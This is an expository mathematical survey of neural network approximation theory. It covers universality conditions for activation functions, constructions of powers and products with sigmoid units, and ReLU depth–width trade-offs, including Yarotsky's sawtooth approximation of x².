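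The paper covers any number of inputs. Its second theorem also allows rotated copies of U, and shows that weighted sums of the copies can approximate every continuous function unless U is polyharmonic. A function is polyharmonic if applying the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate, some number of times turns it into zero. Let U(x) = σ(x_1). Its rotated, rescaled and shifted copies are exactly the units σ(w·x + b) with w ≠ 0. Applying the Laplacian k times to U gives the derivative of σ of order 2k, and if that is zero everywhere, σ is a polynomial. Leshno and colleagues added the case where σ is discontinuous.

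### Why polynomial activation functions fail

If σ is a polynomial of degree k, then σ(w·x + b) is a polynomial in x of total degree at most k. With σ(t) = t², for instance, the unit (3x − y + 2)² has degree 2. Adding units never raises the degree, so a network of any width is a polynomial of total degree at most k. (Extra layers do raise it, but only up to a limit that the depth sets.)

A short calculation gives a definite lower bound on the error. Take σ(t) = t² and the target x³ on the interval from −1 to 1. Every quadratic q satisfies

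−q(−1) + 3q(−1/3) − 3q(1/3) + q(1) = 0,

while the same combination equals 16/9 for x³. If the network is within e of x³ at all four points, the two results can differ by at most (1 + 3 + 3 + 1)e = 8e. So e is at least 2/9, whether the network has ten units or a billion. The four multipliers are a measure μ of the kind that Cybenko had to rule out.

### Why all the others work: from many inputs to one

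The proof that every other activation function works begins by getting rid of the extra inputs. Recall that a ridge function g(a·x) varies only along the direction a. Sums of ridge functions, with any continuous g and any directions, can approximate every continuous function on a compact set. One way to see this is that combinations of the powers (a·x)^k produce every polynomial, as in

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4,

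and polynomials are dense by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem.

Approximating functions of one variable is therefore enough. Suppose a one-input network N(t) is within 0.005 of t²/4 for t between −2 and 2. Then N(x + y) − N(x − y) is within 0.01 of xy on the square where x and y run from −1 to 1. This difference is also a one-hidden-layer network, since σ(λ(x + y) + b) is a unit with weights (λ, λ). For a general target, we add r ridge functions and allow each 1/r of the allowed error. Pinkus's version of the argument also works with fixed continuous features of the input in place of the coordinates, provided the features separate points.

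The directions have to be varied enough. If a two-input network uses only the directions of the axes, it has the form g(x) + h(y), and for every such function F,

F(1, 1) − F(1, −1) − F(−1, 1) + F(−1, −1) = 0.

For the target xy this combination equals 4, so the error is at least 1, which is no better than always outputting 0. Pinkus proves the general rule, which goes back to a 1961 paper by Vostrecov and Kreines. Ridge functions with directions in a set Ω are dense if and only if no nonzero polynomial whose terms all have the same degree vanishes on all of Ω. The polynomial y_1y_2 vanishes on both axes, so those two directions are not enough. In the plane, a set of directions is enough exactly when it includes infinitely many different lines through the origin. In three dimensions even infinitely many directions can fail, for example if they all lie in one plane.

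### Smooth and rough activation functions

Suppose the network has one input and σ is not a polynomial but has derivatives of every order. The k-th derivative of σ(wx + b) with respect to the weight w, taken at w = 0, is x^k times the k-th derivative of σ at b. The derivative in w is a limit of networks, so networks can approximate x^k if the k-th derivative of σ is nonzero at some b. Such a b exists for every k, because otherwise σ would be a polynomial of degree below k. Networks can therefore approximate every polynomial and, by Weierstrass's theorem, every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval.

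ReLU and the step function don't have all these derivatives, so the proof first smooths them. Choose a bump φ, an infinitely differentiable function that is zero outside some bounded interval, and form the convolution

(σ∗φ)(x) = ∫ σ(x − y) φ(y) dy.

This is a moving weighted average of σ. It has derivatives of every order even if σ has jumps, because we can rewrite the integral so that x appears only inside φ.

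The smoothed function is also a limit of networks. If we replace the integral with a sum over m closely spaced points y_i, we get Σ σ(x − y_i) φ(y_i) Δy, which is a network with input weights equal to 1 and biases −y_i. Leshno and colleagues used their two conditions to show that these sums converge uniformly. The discontinuities of σ fit inside finitely many short intervals, which contribute little because σ is bounded, and σ is uniformly continuous outside them.

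So if σ∗φ is not a polynomial for at least one bump φ, the smooth case applies to σ∗φ, and σ is universal. For example, smoothing ReLU with a positive bump gives a function that is 0 far to the left and rises to the right. A polynomial that is 0 on a half-line is 0 everywhere, so the smoothed ReLU is not a polynomial.

### Can every smoothing of a non-polynomial be a polynomial?

The remaining possibility is that σ is not a polynomial but all its smoothings σ∗φ are. If σ is continuous, σ∗φ approaches σ as the bump φ gets narrower with its total area kept at 1, so σ is a limit of polynomials. If the degrees of these polynomials stay below a common bound, σ must itself be a polynomial, which rules this possibility out. The bound is necessary because, by Weierstrass's theorem, every continuous function is a limit of polynomials, including |x|.

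Leshno and colleagues found that bound using Baire's category theorem. Let V_k be the set of bumps φ on a fixed interval for which σ∗φ has degree at most k. By assumption, every bump on the interval belongs to some V_k. By Baire's theorem, if a complete space (one without missing limit points) is a union of countably many closed sets, at least one of them contains a ball. So some V_m contains a ball. Since V_m also contains all sums and multiples of its members, it must contain every bump on the interval, and the degree of σ∗φ is at most m for all of them. The same m works for longer intervals, because a wide bump is a sum of narrow ones.

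A limit of polynomials of degree at most m is also a polynomial of degree at most m, so a continuous σ would have to be a polynomial. If σ is discontinuous, a standard result about generalised derivatives shows that it would have to equal a polynomial almost everywhere. Leshno and colleagues described the common bound on the degrees as folklore and were surprised not to find it in the literature.

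Pinkus's later proof for continuous σ avoids Baire's theorem, and Schwartz had used essentially the same method. It starts from Cybenko's measure μ. Since polynomials are dense and μ is not zero, ∫ x^k dμ(x) is nonzero for some k. Differentiating the equation ∫ (σ∗φ)(wx + b) dμ(x) = 0 k times in w, and then setting w = 0, gives

(σ∗φ)^(k)(b) · ∫ x^k dμ(x) = 0 for every b.

The second factor is nonzero, so the first must be zero. Every smoothing of σ is therefore a polynomial of degree less than k. The same k works for every bump because it depends only on μ.

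If σ has a simple jump, a shorter argument works without smoothing. Suppose σ has different left and right limits at 0. On a bounded interval, σ(wx) with a tiny positive w is close to the right limit for x > 0 and to the left limit for x < 0. Subtracting a constant and rescaling gives an approximate step, and adding such steps gives approximate staircases.

### What the biases do

The theorem allows any weights and biases. Leshno and colleagues stressed that it is false without biases, and gave the sine as an example. Without biases, every unit sin(wx) is an odd function, meaning that its value at −x is minus its value at x, and sums of these units are odd too. An odd function is 0 at x = 0, where cos x is 1. The network's maximum error in approximating cos x on the interval from −1 to 1 is therefore at least 1, no better than always outputting 0. With biases, a single unit can represent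 cos x exactly, since sin(x + π/2) = cos x.

Sigmoid networks need biases as well. Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1 for the sigmoid, every bias-free network F with one input satisfies F(1) + F(−1) = 2F(0). For the target x², the left side is 2 and the right side is 0, so the maximum error of F on the interval from −1 to 1 is at least 1/2, which is no better than the constant function 1/2. Bias-free ReLU networks always output 0 at x = 0, so they cannot approximate the constant function 1.

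Exponential units do not need biases. Because e^(wx + b) = e^b · e^(wx), a bias only rescales the unit, which the output coefficient can already do. Pinkus gives a general criterion for activation functions that, like the exponential and the sine, equal their Taylor series everywhere. A one-input network without biases can approximate every continuous function on an interval exactly when linear combinations of the powers of x in the activation function's Taylor series at 0 can. The series for e^x contains every power of x, while the series for sin x contains only the odd powers.

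For some activation functions, the input weights can stay fixed and only the biases need to vary. Pinkus shows that linear combinations of shifted copies of a continuous function are dense if the function is not zero everywhere and its absolute value has a finite integral over the whole line. The function e^(−t²) meets these conditions, as do sigmoid(t) − sigmoid(t − 1) and ReLU(t) − 2ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2). Since the last two are built from shifted sigmoids and ReLUs, sigmoid and ReLU units with all input weights equal to 1 are universal for one input. Shifted copies of the sine are not enough, because sin(x + b) is always a combination of sin x and cos x.

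| Activation function | Any biases, weights fixed at 1 | Any weights, no biases | Any weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−t²) | universal | not universal | universal |
| Sigmoid | universal | not universal | universal |
| ReLU | universal | not universal | universal |
| sin t | not universal | not universal | universal |
| e^t | not universal | universal | universal |
| t² | not universal | not universal | not universal |

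The table is for networks with one input, on an interval around 0.

### Unbounded inputs

The results so far concern compact sets. On the whole real line, activation functions that all satisfy the theorem's condition can differ greatly in what their networks approximate. A sigmoid network of one variable levels off at both ends and a ReLU network ends in two straight rays, while sin x keeps oscillating between −1 and 1. Any network of either kind therefore has a worst-case error of at least 1 in approximating sin x, which is again no better than the constant 0, whereas a single sine unit represents sin x exactly.

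Uniform approximation over the whole space is still possible for some targets. Neufeld and Schmocker (2024), in *Universal Approximation Results for Neural Networks with Non-Polynomial Activation Function*, cite work by van Nuland on continuous functions that fade to zero at infinity. With two inputs, combining units can approximate this fading, even though each unit's output is constant in directions perpendicular to its weights. For example, we can average N ridge-shaped bumps that cross at the origin in N different directions. The average is 1 at the origin and at most about 1/N far away, where a point lies on at most one ridge.

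Approximating other targets requires a looser measure of error. In 1991, Hornik averaged the error over a probability distribution on the whole input space, such as a normal distribution. His result holds for any such distribution, but only for bounded σ. Neufeld and Schmocker extended the result to unbounded activation functions such as ReLU, for distributions that give large inputs little enough probability.

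They also proved a weighted version of uniform approximation. Choose an exponent γ > 0, and suppose that σ is continuous, is not a polynomial and grows more slowly than (1 + |t|)^γ. Then for every continuous f that grows more slowly than (1 + ‖x‖)^γ, where ‖x‖ is the length of x, and for every ε > 0, some one-hidden-layer network F satisfies

|F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε(1 + ‖x‖)^γ for all x.

If σ has enough derivatives and their growth is similarly limited, F can also approximate the derivatives of f in the same sense, which is useful for differential equations.

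The guarantee is weak far from the origin. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a sigmoid network can approximate sin x in this sense, but the permitted error reaches 1 at |x| = 99, and beyond that point an output of 0 satisfies the bound. The network therefore has to follow only about 31 periods of the sine, which the ordinary theorem for compact sets already guarantees is possible.

### Nearly every activation function passes

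Hutter calls universality "a very mild condition". Sigmoid, tanh, ReLU, GELU and SiLU all satisfy it, because they are continuous and not polynomials, so it does little to help a designer choose between them. The other properties Hutter lists as desirable are mostly practical, such as being fast to compute and having a slope that doesn't vanish too quickly for large inputs.

Hutter states that any continuous σ that is not a polynomial also lets a network with T hidden units pass exactly through any T data points with different inputs, so this property doesn't distinguish the five either.

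The theorem also applies however close σ is to a polynomial, as long as it isn't one. For example, t² + 10^(−9) sin t satisfies the condition, although it is nearly indistinguishable from t² on ordinary inputs. A network needs enormous output coefficients to use the sine term. If their absolute values add up to at most a million, the sine terms contribute at most 0.001 in total, and the rest of the network is a quadratic, so the network's error on x³ is at least 0.22.

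Leshno and colleagues pointed out that, for some continuous σ, a single unit can approximate any continuous function of one variable on an interval. The polynomials with rational coefficients are countable, so σ can contain a copy of each on its own stretch of the real line, with the copies joined continuously. To approximate a target function, we pick a polynomial close to it, then choose a weight and a bias that map the interval onto that polynomial's stretch, which may be extremely far along the line. This σ and ReLU both meet the theorem's criterion, but Hornik had warned in 1991 that universality does not mean that all activation functions "will perform equally well in specific learning problems".

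## How do smooth units such as the sigmoid produce powers and products?

Three sigmoid units can approximate x² as closely as desired on any bounded interval, and four can approximate xy, even though no unit multiplies its inputs together. This works by giving the units tiny input weights so that their outputs are nearly equal, combining the outputs so that almost everything cancels, and scaling up what is left. Reducing the error doesn't require more units, but the output weights grow without limit as the error approaches zero.

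### From derivatives to differences

The k-th derivative of a unit σ(wx + b) with respect to w, taken at w = 0, is x^k σ^(k)(b). Dividing by the number σ^(k)(b) leaves x^k.

A network can't differentiate, but it can subtract. For k = 1 and a small step h,

[σ(b + hx) − σ(b − hx)] / (2hσ′(b)) ≈ x.

Two units that merely return their input look pointless, but deep networks of smooth units need them to carry a number past a layer. (ReLU units do this exactly.)

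For a general power, take k + 1 units and combine them with binomial coefficients of alternating sign:

Σ (−1)^(k−j) C(k, j) σ(b + (j − k/2)hx) ≈ h^k σ^(k)(b) x^k, where j runs from 0 to k.

The coefficients are 1, −2, 1 for the square and 1, −3, 3, −1 for the cube, up to an overall sign. A Taylor expansion of every unit around b shows why this works. The binomial coefficients make the terms in x^0, x^1, …, x^(k−1) cancel, so x^k is the lowest power left. The terms in x^(k+1) also cancel because the input weights are symmetric around zero. Dividing the sum by h^k σ^(k)(b) then gives x^k with an error roughly proportional to h².

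Leshno and colleagues needed only the fact that such differences converge. Hutter states that r units are enough to approximate every polynomial of degree below r, so 3x³ − x + 2 takes four units, the same number as x³ alone. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017) give a short proof in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*. They take any k + 1 different input weights and cut off each unit's Taylor series at degree k. If σ and its first k derivatives are all nonzero at the bias b, these k + 1 polynomials are linearly independent, and combinations of them produce every polynomial of degree at most k.

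### Choosing the bias

The construction divides by σ^(k)(b), so it needs a bias b where that derivative is not zero. If σ is smooth and not a polynomial, such a bias exists for every k, which the proof of universality also required. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a stronger theorem from 1954, which shows that a single b works for every k.

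For the sigmoid, b = 1 is such a point. Since σ′ = σ − σ², every derivative of σ is a nonzero polynomial in σ with integer coefficients. For example, the second is σ − 3σ² + 2σ³. The value σ(1) = e/(1 + e) is transcendental because e is, meaning it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. So no derivative of the sigmoid is zero at 1.

The obvious choice, b = 0, fails for the square. Because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1 and σ(0) = 1/2,

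σ(hx) + σ(−hx) − 2σ(0) = 0

for every x and every h. There is nothing left to magnify. The same symmetry makes every even derivative of the sigmoid, from the second onwards, equal zero at 0.

Odd powers have no such problem, and for tanh the symmetry even saves units. Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), the four units of the cube merge into two, without biases:

x³ ≈ [3 tanh(hx/2) − tanh(3hx/2)] / h³.

At h = 0.1 and x = 1 this gives 0.990.

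### Squaring with three sigmoid units

With b = 1, the square is

x² ≈ [σ(1 + hx) + σ(1 − hx) − 2σ(1)] / (h² σ″(1)), where σ″(1) ≈ −0.0909.

The relative error is about 0.113(hx)² when hx is small. The outer two units each have an output weight of size 1/(0.0909h²), and the middle unit's weight is twice as large with the opposite sign. The last column of the table shows how much error rounding can add if the computer stores the three unit outputs in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits.

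| h | Error of the formula at x = 1 | Size of the outer output weights | Largest error from rounding the unit outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 11 | 0.0000013 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 1,100 | 0.00013 |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 110,000 | 0.013 |
| 0.001 | 0.00000011 | 11,000,000 | 1.3 |

At h = 0.001 the formula is accurate to seven digits, but rounding may make the computed answer worthless. The three outputs combine to about −9 × 10⁻⁸ before the division, while neighbouring single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The formula's error and the rounding error balance near h = 0.06, so the smallest total error that single precision can guarantee is roughly 0.001. With double precision, which has about 16 digits, it is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸. In both cases, cancellation loses about half of the available digits.

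The error depends on the product hx, so the interval matters as much as h. With h = 0.1, the formula is 10% off at x = 10. For larger x the sigmoids level off, and the network's output stays below 509 however large x becomes. To bring the error on the interval from −10 to 10 back to 0.1%, we have to cut h to 0.01, which makes the output weights a hundred times larger.

Higher powers need larger output weights. For x³ with b = 1 and h = 0.1, the relative error at x = 1 is still only 0.2%, but the largest output weight is about 85,000.

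### Multiplying two numbers

Once a network can square, it can multiply, through the earlier identity xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4. Each square takes three units, but the middle unit is the same constant in both and cancels. That leaves the gate that Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, proposed:

xy ≈ [σ(b + h(x + y)) + σ(b − h(x + y)) − σ(b + h(x − y)) − σ(b − h(x − y))] / (4h² σ″(b)).

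With b = 1 and h = 0.1, four sigmoid units give 1 × 1 ≈ 0.9955, with output weights of about 275. Lin and colleagues concede that gradient descent cannot reach arbitrarily large weights, but they consider a step of about 0.1 reasonably good already, and these numbers agree. (Their text says that the gate becomes exact as the scale of the input weights goes to infinity. It should go to zero, as their own figure caption has it.)

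*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) builds its multiplication gate from a different identity, uv = [(u + v)² − u² − v²]/2. With the three-unit square, this gate takes seven units because the constants no longer cancel. To multiply k numbers as large as M, the construction first divides each by M, then multiplies the final product by M^k, so a wide input range also makes the output weights large.

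Inputs that are only ever 0 or 1 are much easier. Their product is 1 exactly when all k of them are 1, so one steep unit is enough:

σ(β(x_1 + … + x_k − k + ½)).

The sigmoid's argument is at least β/2 if every input is 1 and at most −β/2 otherwise. With β = 46, the error is about 10⁻¹⁰. Lin and colleagues give β = 23 for ten decimal places, but that value achieves only about five. This gate uses the flat ends of the sigmoid, whereas the gate for real numbers uses its curvature at a single point.

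### Monomials in several variables

The four-unit gate is a special case of a formula for any number of factors. To multiply m numbers q_1, …, q_m, take one unit for every way of putting a plus or minus sign in front of each:

q_1q_2…q_m ≈ Σ (s_1s_2…s_m) σ(b + h(s_1q_1 + … + s_mq_m)) / (2^m h^m σ^(m)(b)),

where each s_i is 1 or −1. Expand the units again. Summing over both signs of s_i removes every term in which q_i has an even exponent, including exponent zero. A surviving term must therefore contain every factor at least once, and the lowest such term is the product itself.

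A monomial such as x²y is the product q_1q_2q_3 with q_1 = q_2 = x and q_3 = y. This product takes eight units, but those with identical input weights can be merged. The two signs in front of x add up to 2, 0 or −2, and y has two possible signs, so six different units remain. In general, x_1^(r_1)·…·x_d^(r_d) takes (r_1 + 1)(r_2 + 1)…(r_d + 1) units, which agrees with the k + 1 units for x^k.

Liu and colleagues prove an explicit error bound for this construction and show that weights of order (1/ε)^m are enough for an error of ε. Their proof assumes only that σ has m + 1 derivatives. For activation functions with more derivatives, such as the sigmoid, the symmetry makes the error proportional to h² instead of h, so weights of order (1/ε)^(m/2) are enough. For example, approximating the square with b = 1 takes outer weights of about 1.25/ε.

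This method takes 2^n units to multiply n different numbers in one hidden layer. With tanh and no biases, the eight units for three numbers merge into four, just as the units for x³ did, so Lin and colleagues' claim that no network can do it with fewer than 2^n is too strong. Rolnick and Tegmark restrict the claim to networks without biases whose activation function has nonzero Taylor coefficients at 0 up to the degree of the monomial. If the network's Taylor polynomial of that degree must equal the monomial, the smallest possible width is exactly (r_1 + 1)…(r_d + 1).

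They claim the same minimum for uniform approximation, assuming nonzero Taylor coefficients up to twice the degree, but this claim can fail. The activation function σ(t) = t² + sin t + cos t satisfies the assumption, so the theorem would require three units for x². But the single unit σ(wx)/w² is within 1.5/w² of x² for every x. The minimum therefore depends on more than the Taylor coefficients at one point.

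A deeper network avoids the exponential number of units by multiplying the numbers in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. For 32 numbers, this takes 31 four-unit gates in five layers, or 124 units, while the one-layer formula takes 2³², more than four billion. Rolnick and Tegmark treat powers similarly and show that x^d needs at most 7⌈log₂ d⌉ units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

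Depth also keeps the output weights smaller. Ten squaring gates in a row, with 30 sigmoid units in total, produce x^1024. Each squaring roughly doubles the relative error of its input, so at x = 1 the total error is about 1,023 times that of one gate. With h = 0.003, the total is still only 0.1%, and no output weight exceeds 2.5 million. In a single layer, the output weights would grow like h^(−1024) as h shrinks.

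### One unit per coefficient

Chong (2020) showed in *A Closer Look at the Approximation Capabilities of Neural Networks* that one hidden layer of C(n+d, d) units, one per coefficient, is enough to approximate every polynomial of total degree at most n in d variables to any accuracy. For example, six units are enough for every quadratic in two variables, and 20 are enough for every cubic in three.

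For smooth σ, the argument extends Rolnick and Tegmark's from one variable to several. It uses N = C(n+d, d) units σ(b + h a_i·x), where the a_i are N different directions and b is a bias at which σ and its first n derivatives are nonzero. Truncating each unit's Taylor series at degree n gives N polynomials in x. Chong proves that these are linearly independent for almost every choice of directions, so they span the space of polynomials of degree at most n, which has dimension N. When the target changes to another polynomial in this space, only the output weights have to change.

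Reducing h lowers the error but requires larger output weights. The part of each unit that has degree n in x carries a factor of h^n, so recovering it takes output weights of order h^(−n). These weights also multiply the neglected remainder, which is of order h^(n+1), leaving an error of order h.

If a sequence of three-unit sigmoid networks approaches x² on an interval, some weight or bias must grow without limit. Otherwise, a subsequence of the weights and biases would converge, and the network with the limiting values would equal x² on the interval. The two functions would then agree on the whole real line, which is impossible because the network is bounded there and x² is not. It also follows that no three-unit network is the best approximation to x², since another always has a smaller error.

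Even with a fixed number of units, the amount of information needed grows as the allowed error shrinks. For the three-unit square to have an error of ε, the unit outputs must be computed to within roughly ε², which takes about twice as many digits as the answer has.

Chong's theorem is false as stated because it covers every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, including ReLU. It would imply that three ReLU units can approximate x² arbitrarily well. Three ReLU units produce at most four straight pieces, so on the interval from −1 to 1 at least one piece has length 1/2 or more, and the maximum error on that piece is at least 1/32. Rolnick and Tegmark state that their own version fails for ReLU.

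Chong also says that the output weights can be as small as we like without adding units. That is false for the sigmoid, because the weighted sum of three units with output weights below 0.01 varies by less than 0.03, while x² varies by 1 on the same interval. The output weights can be small if we add more units. For example, 1.1 million copies of a unit with output weight 0.001 contribute the same amount as one copy with output weight 1,100.

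### Constructions that limit the weights

Besides increasing rounding error, large weights loosen one bound on how fast a network's output can change. This bound is calculated by multiplying the sizes of the weights, layer by layer, by the steepest slope of σ. For the three-unit network that approximates x², it is 5.5/h, or 55 at h = 0.1, although x² has a slope of at most 2 on the interval from −1 to 1. A robustness guarantee based on this bound would greatly underestimate how well the network tolerates altered inputs.

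In *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025) study what error is possible when the weights and biases are limited. They measure each layer by its largest row sum of absolute weights and biases, and cap the product of these sizes at K. Their upper bound starts with monomials, like the constructions above. The three-unit square needs a K of about 44/h², so its error at x = 1 is about 5/K. Splitting units into copies doesn't lower K because the row sum stays the same.

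Another way to limit the weights is to keep the powers low. Approximating a complicated function with one polynomial may take a high degree n, and the output weights then grow like h^(−n). Liu and colleagues instead cut the input cube into small cells and use a separate low-degree polynomial on each. Steep units, combined in pairs or fours, act as switches that are close to 1 inside a cell and close to 0 outside it. Multiplication gates combine each polynomial with its switch. The degree depends only on the smoothness of the target, so adding cells reduces the error without raising the powers.

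The resulting networks have six hidden layers for uniform approximation, and their weights stay below a multiple of a fixed power of 1/ε. For one input and a target with two bounded derivatives, that power is 7, so at ε = 0.01 the limit is a multiple of 10¹⁴. A good network probably does not need weights that large, and Liu and colleagues say they have not determined the best trade-off between width and weights. The limit is enough for them to bound the number of training samples, because that bound depends on the weight limit only through its logarithm. But it does not ensure that the weights are small enough for single-precision computation.

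Constructions for tanh networks follow a similar plan. Liu and colleagues list one from 2021 by De Ryck, Lanthaler and Mishra that has only two hidden layers and also limits the weights. It matches the best possible rate only if we count only the nonzero weights, and the full network is considerably larger. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review tanh constructions that join local polynomials with smooth, overlapping switches whose values add up to approximately 1. These constructions approximate both the target and its derivatives. The review also covers combinations of tanh subnetworks with limited weights, where the guarantee depends on the size of the weights and allows any width. Chong's theorem instead fixes the width and lets the weights grow.

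## How do ReLU networks approximate polynomials without a Taylor series?

The sigmoid construction of x² magnifies the second derivative of the activation function, and ReLU has no second derivative to magnify. If the bias b is not 0 and the step h is small enough, b + hx and b − hx lie on the same side of the kink, where ReLU is a straight line, so

ReLU(b + hx) + ReLU(b − hx) − 2ReLU(b) = 0.

At b = 0, where ReLU has no derivative, the same combination equals h|x|. Dividing by h gives |x|, which no choice of h or output weight can turn into x².

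ReLU networks approximate x² by joining many short straight pieces. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) shows that deep networks need few units to produce many pieces, because each extra layer of three units doubles the number of pieces.

### What ReLU networks represent exactly

Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise-linear function. The input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and on each region the output has the form w·x + b. Conversely, every continuous piecewise-linear function can be computed exactly by some ReLU network.

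A ReLU network can compute any continuous function of one input that is made of finitely many straight pieces. To prove this, we start with the leftmost piece, extended as a line, and add a term c·ReLU(x − t) at each kink t, where c is the change in slope. Yarotsky shows that M + 1 units are enough for M kinks. Replacing ReLU with another continuous activation function made of a few straight pieces therefore changes the size of a network only by a constant factor.

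With more inputs, the kinks lie along lines or planes, and the number of layers starts to matter. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every continuous piecewise-linear function of d inputs is a sum of terms ±max(L_1, …, L_(d+1)), where each L_i has the form w·x + b. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) explains that if k hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of d + 1 numbers, then k hidden layers are also enough to represent all these functions.

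The pairwise method from earlier does this with ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ hidden layers. Hertrich and three colleagues conjectured in 2021 that fewer would not be enough. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) disproved this by showing that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of five numbers, where the pairwise method needs three. It also lowered the general bound to ⌈log₃(d − 1)⌉ + 1.

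*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proves that two hidden layers can represent every continuous piecewise-linear function, whatever the number of inputs. One layer is not enough for two or more inputs, since it cannot represent max(0, x, y). The paper gives two proofs, one of which Claude Code, an AI coding agent, translated into the proof-checking language Lean.

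Both proofs use building blocks of the form

max(c·x, max(a_1·x, b_1·x) + max(a_2·x, b_2·x) + …).

The first hidden layer computes the inner maxima and the second computes the outer one. A weighted sum of such blocks equals the maximum of n numbers, apart from a remainder. Each term in the remainder is constant along some direction. These terms reduce to maxima of fewer numbers, and the same argument applies to them.

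The known two-layer networks can be enormous. For the maximum of ten numbers, the explicit size formula in Zimmermann's *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026) gives 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, whereas the pairwise method uses 31 units in four layers. Nobody knows how much of this width is necessary. Safran's *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that the width at such depths must grow faster than the number of inputs, but this lower bound is far below the width given by Zimmermann's formula. According to Myrisiotis's *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (2026), none of the three known two-layer constructions is known to have a total size polynomial in the number of inputs.

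The result also depends on allowing arbitrary fractions as weights. Myrisiotis notes that with integer weights, k hidden layers can compute the maximum of n numbers only if n ≤ 2^k, so the pairwise method is optimal. *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth* (2025) shows that computing max(0, x_1, …, x_n) takes at least ⌈log₃(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers if all the weights are finite decimals.

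Functions of two inputs are much easier to represent. *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* (2025) proves that a network with two hidden layers can represent a piecewise affine function with p pieces using a number of units proportional to p.

Layers beyond the second do not let ReLU networks represent anything new, but they can greatly reduce the number of units needed, as they do for x².

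### Building x² from a tooth

Between x = a and x = b, the straight line joining the ends of the curve x² lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x). This gap is largest at the midpoint, where it equals (b − a)²/4.

Let f_m be the function that joins the 2^m + 1 points of the curve y = x² at x = 0, 1/2^m, 2/2^m, …, 1 with straight lines. Each of its 2^m pieces spans an interval of length 1/2^m, so its largest error is (1/2^m)²/4 = 2^(−2m−2).

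To compute f_m, Yarotsky starts from the tooth function

g(x) = 2x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2, and g(x) = 2(1 − x) for 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1.

Two ReLU units represent the tooth function on [0, 1] as g(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2). As x moves from 0 to 1, g(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying g again traces the tooth twice, forwards and then backwards, which produces two teeth of half the width. Let g_s be the function that applies g s times. It has 2^(s−1) teeth and 2^s straight pieces, and it equals 0 at the even multiples of 1/2^s and 1 at the odd ones.

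Now compare f_(m−1) with f_m. They agree at the points that f_(m−1) already joins. Halfway between two of these points, f_m is exact and f_(m−1) is too high by (1/2^(m−1))²/4 = 1/4^m. The difference between the two functions is therefore a row of teeth of height 1/4^m, which is g_m(x)/4^m. Since f_0(x) = x, subtracting these differences one after another gives

f_m(x) = x − g_1(x)/4 − g_2(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m.

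For example, at x = 0.3 the first three sawtooth values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. So f_3(0.3) = 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.00625 = 0.09375, compared with the true value of 0.09.

The teeth in each sawtooth have equal heights because the second derivative of x² is constant. For x³, the gap between the curve and its chord at an interval's midpoint c is proportional to c, so a single sawtooth with equal teeth cannot match the gaps across intervals of the same width.

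*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, represents f_m as a network with m hidden layers of at most three units each. Two units compute the next sawtooth from the previous one, and the third passes on the running total. ReLU leaves this total unchanged because the total is never negative. The first layer needs only two units, so the network has 3m − 1 units for m ≥ 1.

| m | Straight pieces | Largest error | Units with m hidden layers | Units with one hidden layer |
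|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/16 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/64 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/256 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/4,194,304 | 29 | 1,024 |

No weight in the deep network exceeds 4, however accurate the network is, whereas the three-unit sigmoid network needs larger output weights as its accuracy increases. A rounding error in x doubles with each application of g, but the formula divides the s-th sawtooth by 4^s, so the error's effect on the output shrinks from one term to the next.

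Replacing x by |x|, which takes two ReLU units, extends the construction to the interval from −1 to 1. *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (2024) uses this version and notes that f_m(|x|) is never below x². For inputs between −M and M, M²f_m(|x|/M) approximates x² with a largest error of M²/4^(m+1), so doubling the range requires one extra layer to keep the same error.

### With one hidden layer, every piece costs a unit

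As shown earlier, three ReLU units cannot approximate x² arbitrarily well because their output has a limited number of straight pieces. Similarly, n units in one hidden layer produce at most n + 1 pieces, so their largest error in approximating x² on the interval from 0 to 1 is at least 1/(8(n + 1)²).

For an error of at most one millionth, a network with one hidden layer therefore needs at least 353 units, while Yarotsky's network needs 26 units in nine layers. For an error of at most 10^(−12), the network with one hidden layer needs at least 353,553 units, and Yarotsky's needs 56 units in 19 layers. Making the error a million times smaller multiplies the minimum for one hidden layer by about a thousand but only about doubles the size of Yarotsky's network.

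Two or three hidden layers help, but any fixed depth has a similar limit. Yarotsky shows that a network with H hidden layers and U units has at most (2U)^H straight pieces along any line. Approximating x² to within ε therefore takes at least ½(8ε)^(−1/(2H)) units. For two hidden layers and ε = 10^(−12), that is at least 298 units. The lower bound grows at the same rate in 1/ε, with a different constant, for every function that has continuous second derivatives and is not of the form w·x + b.

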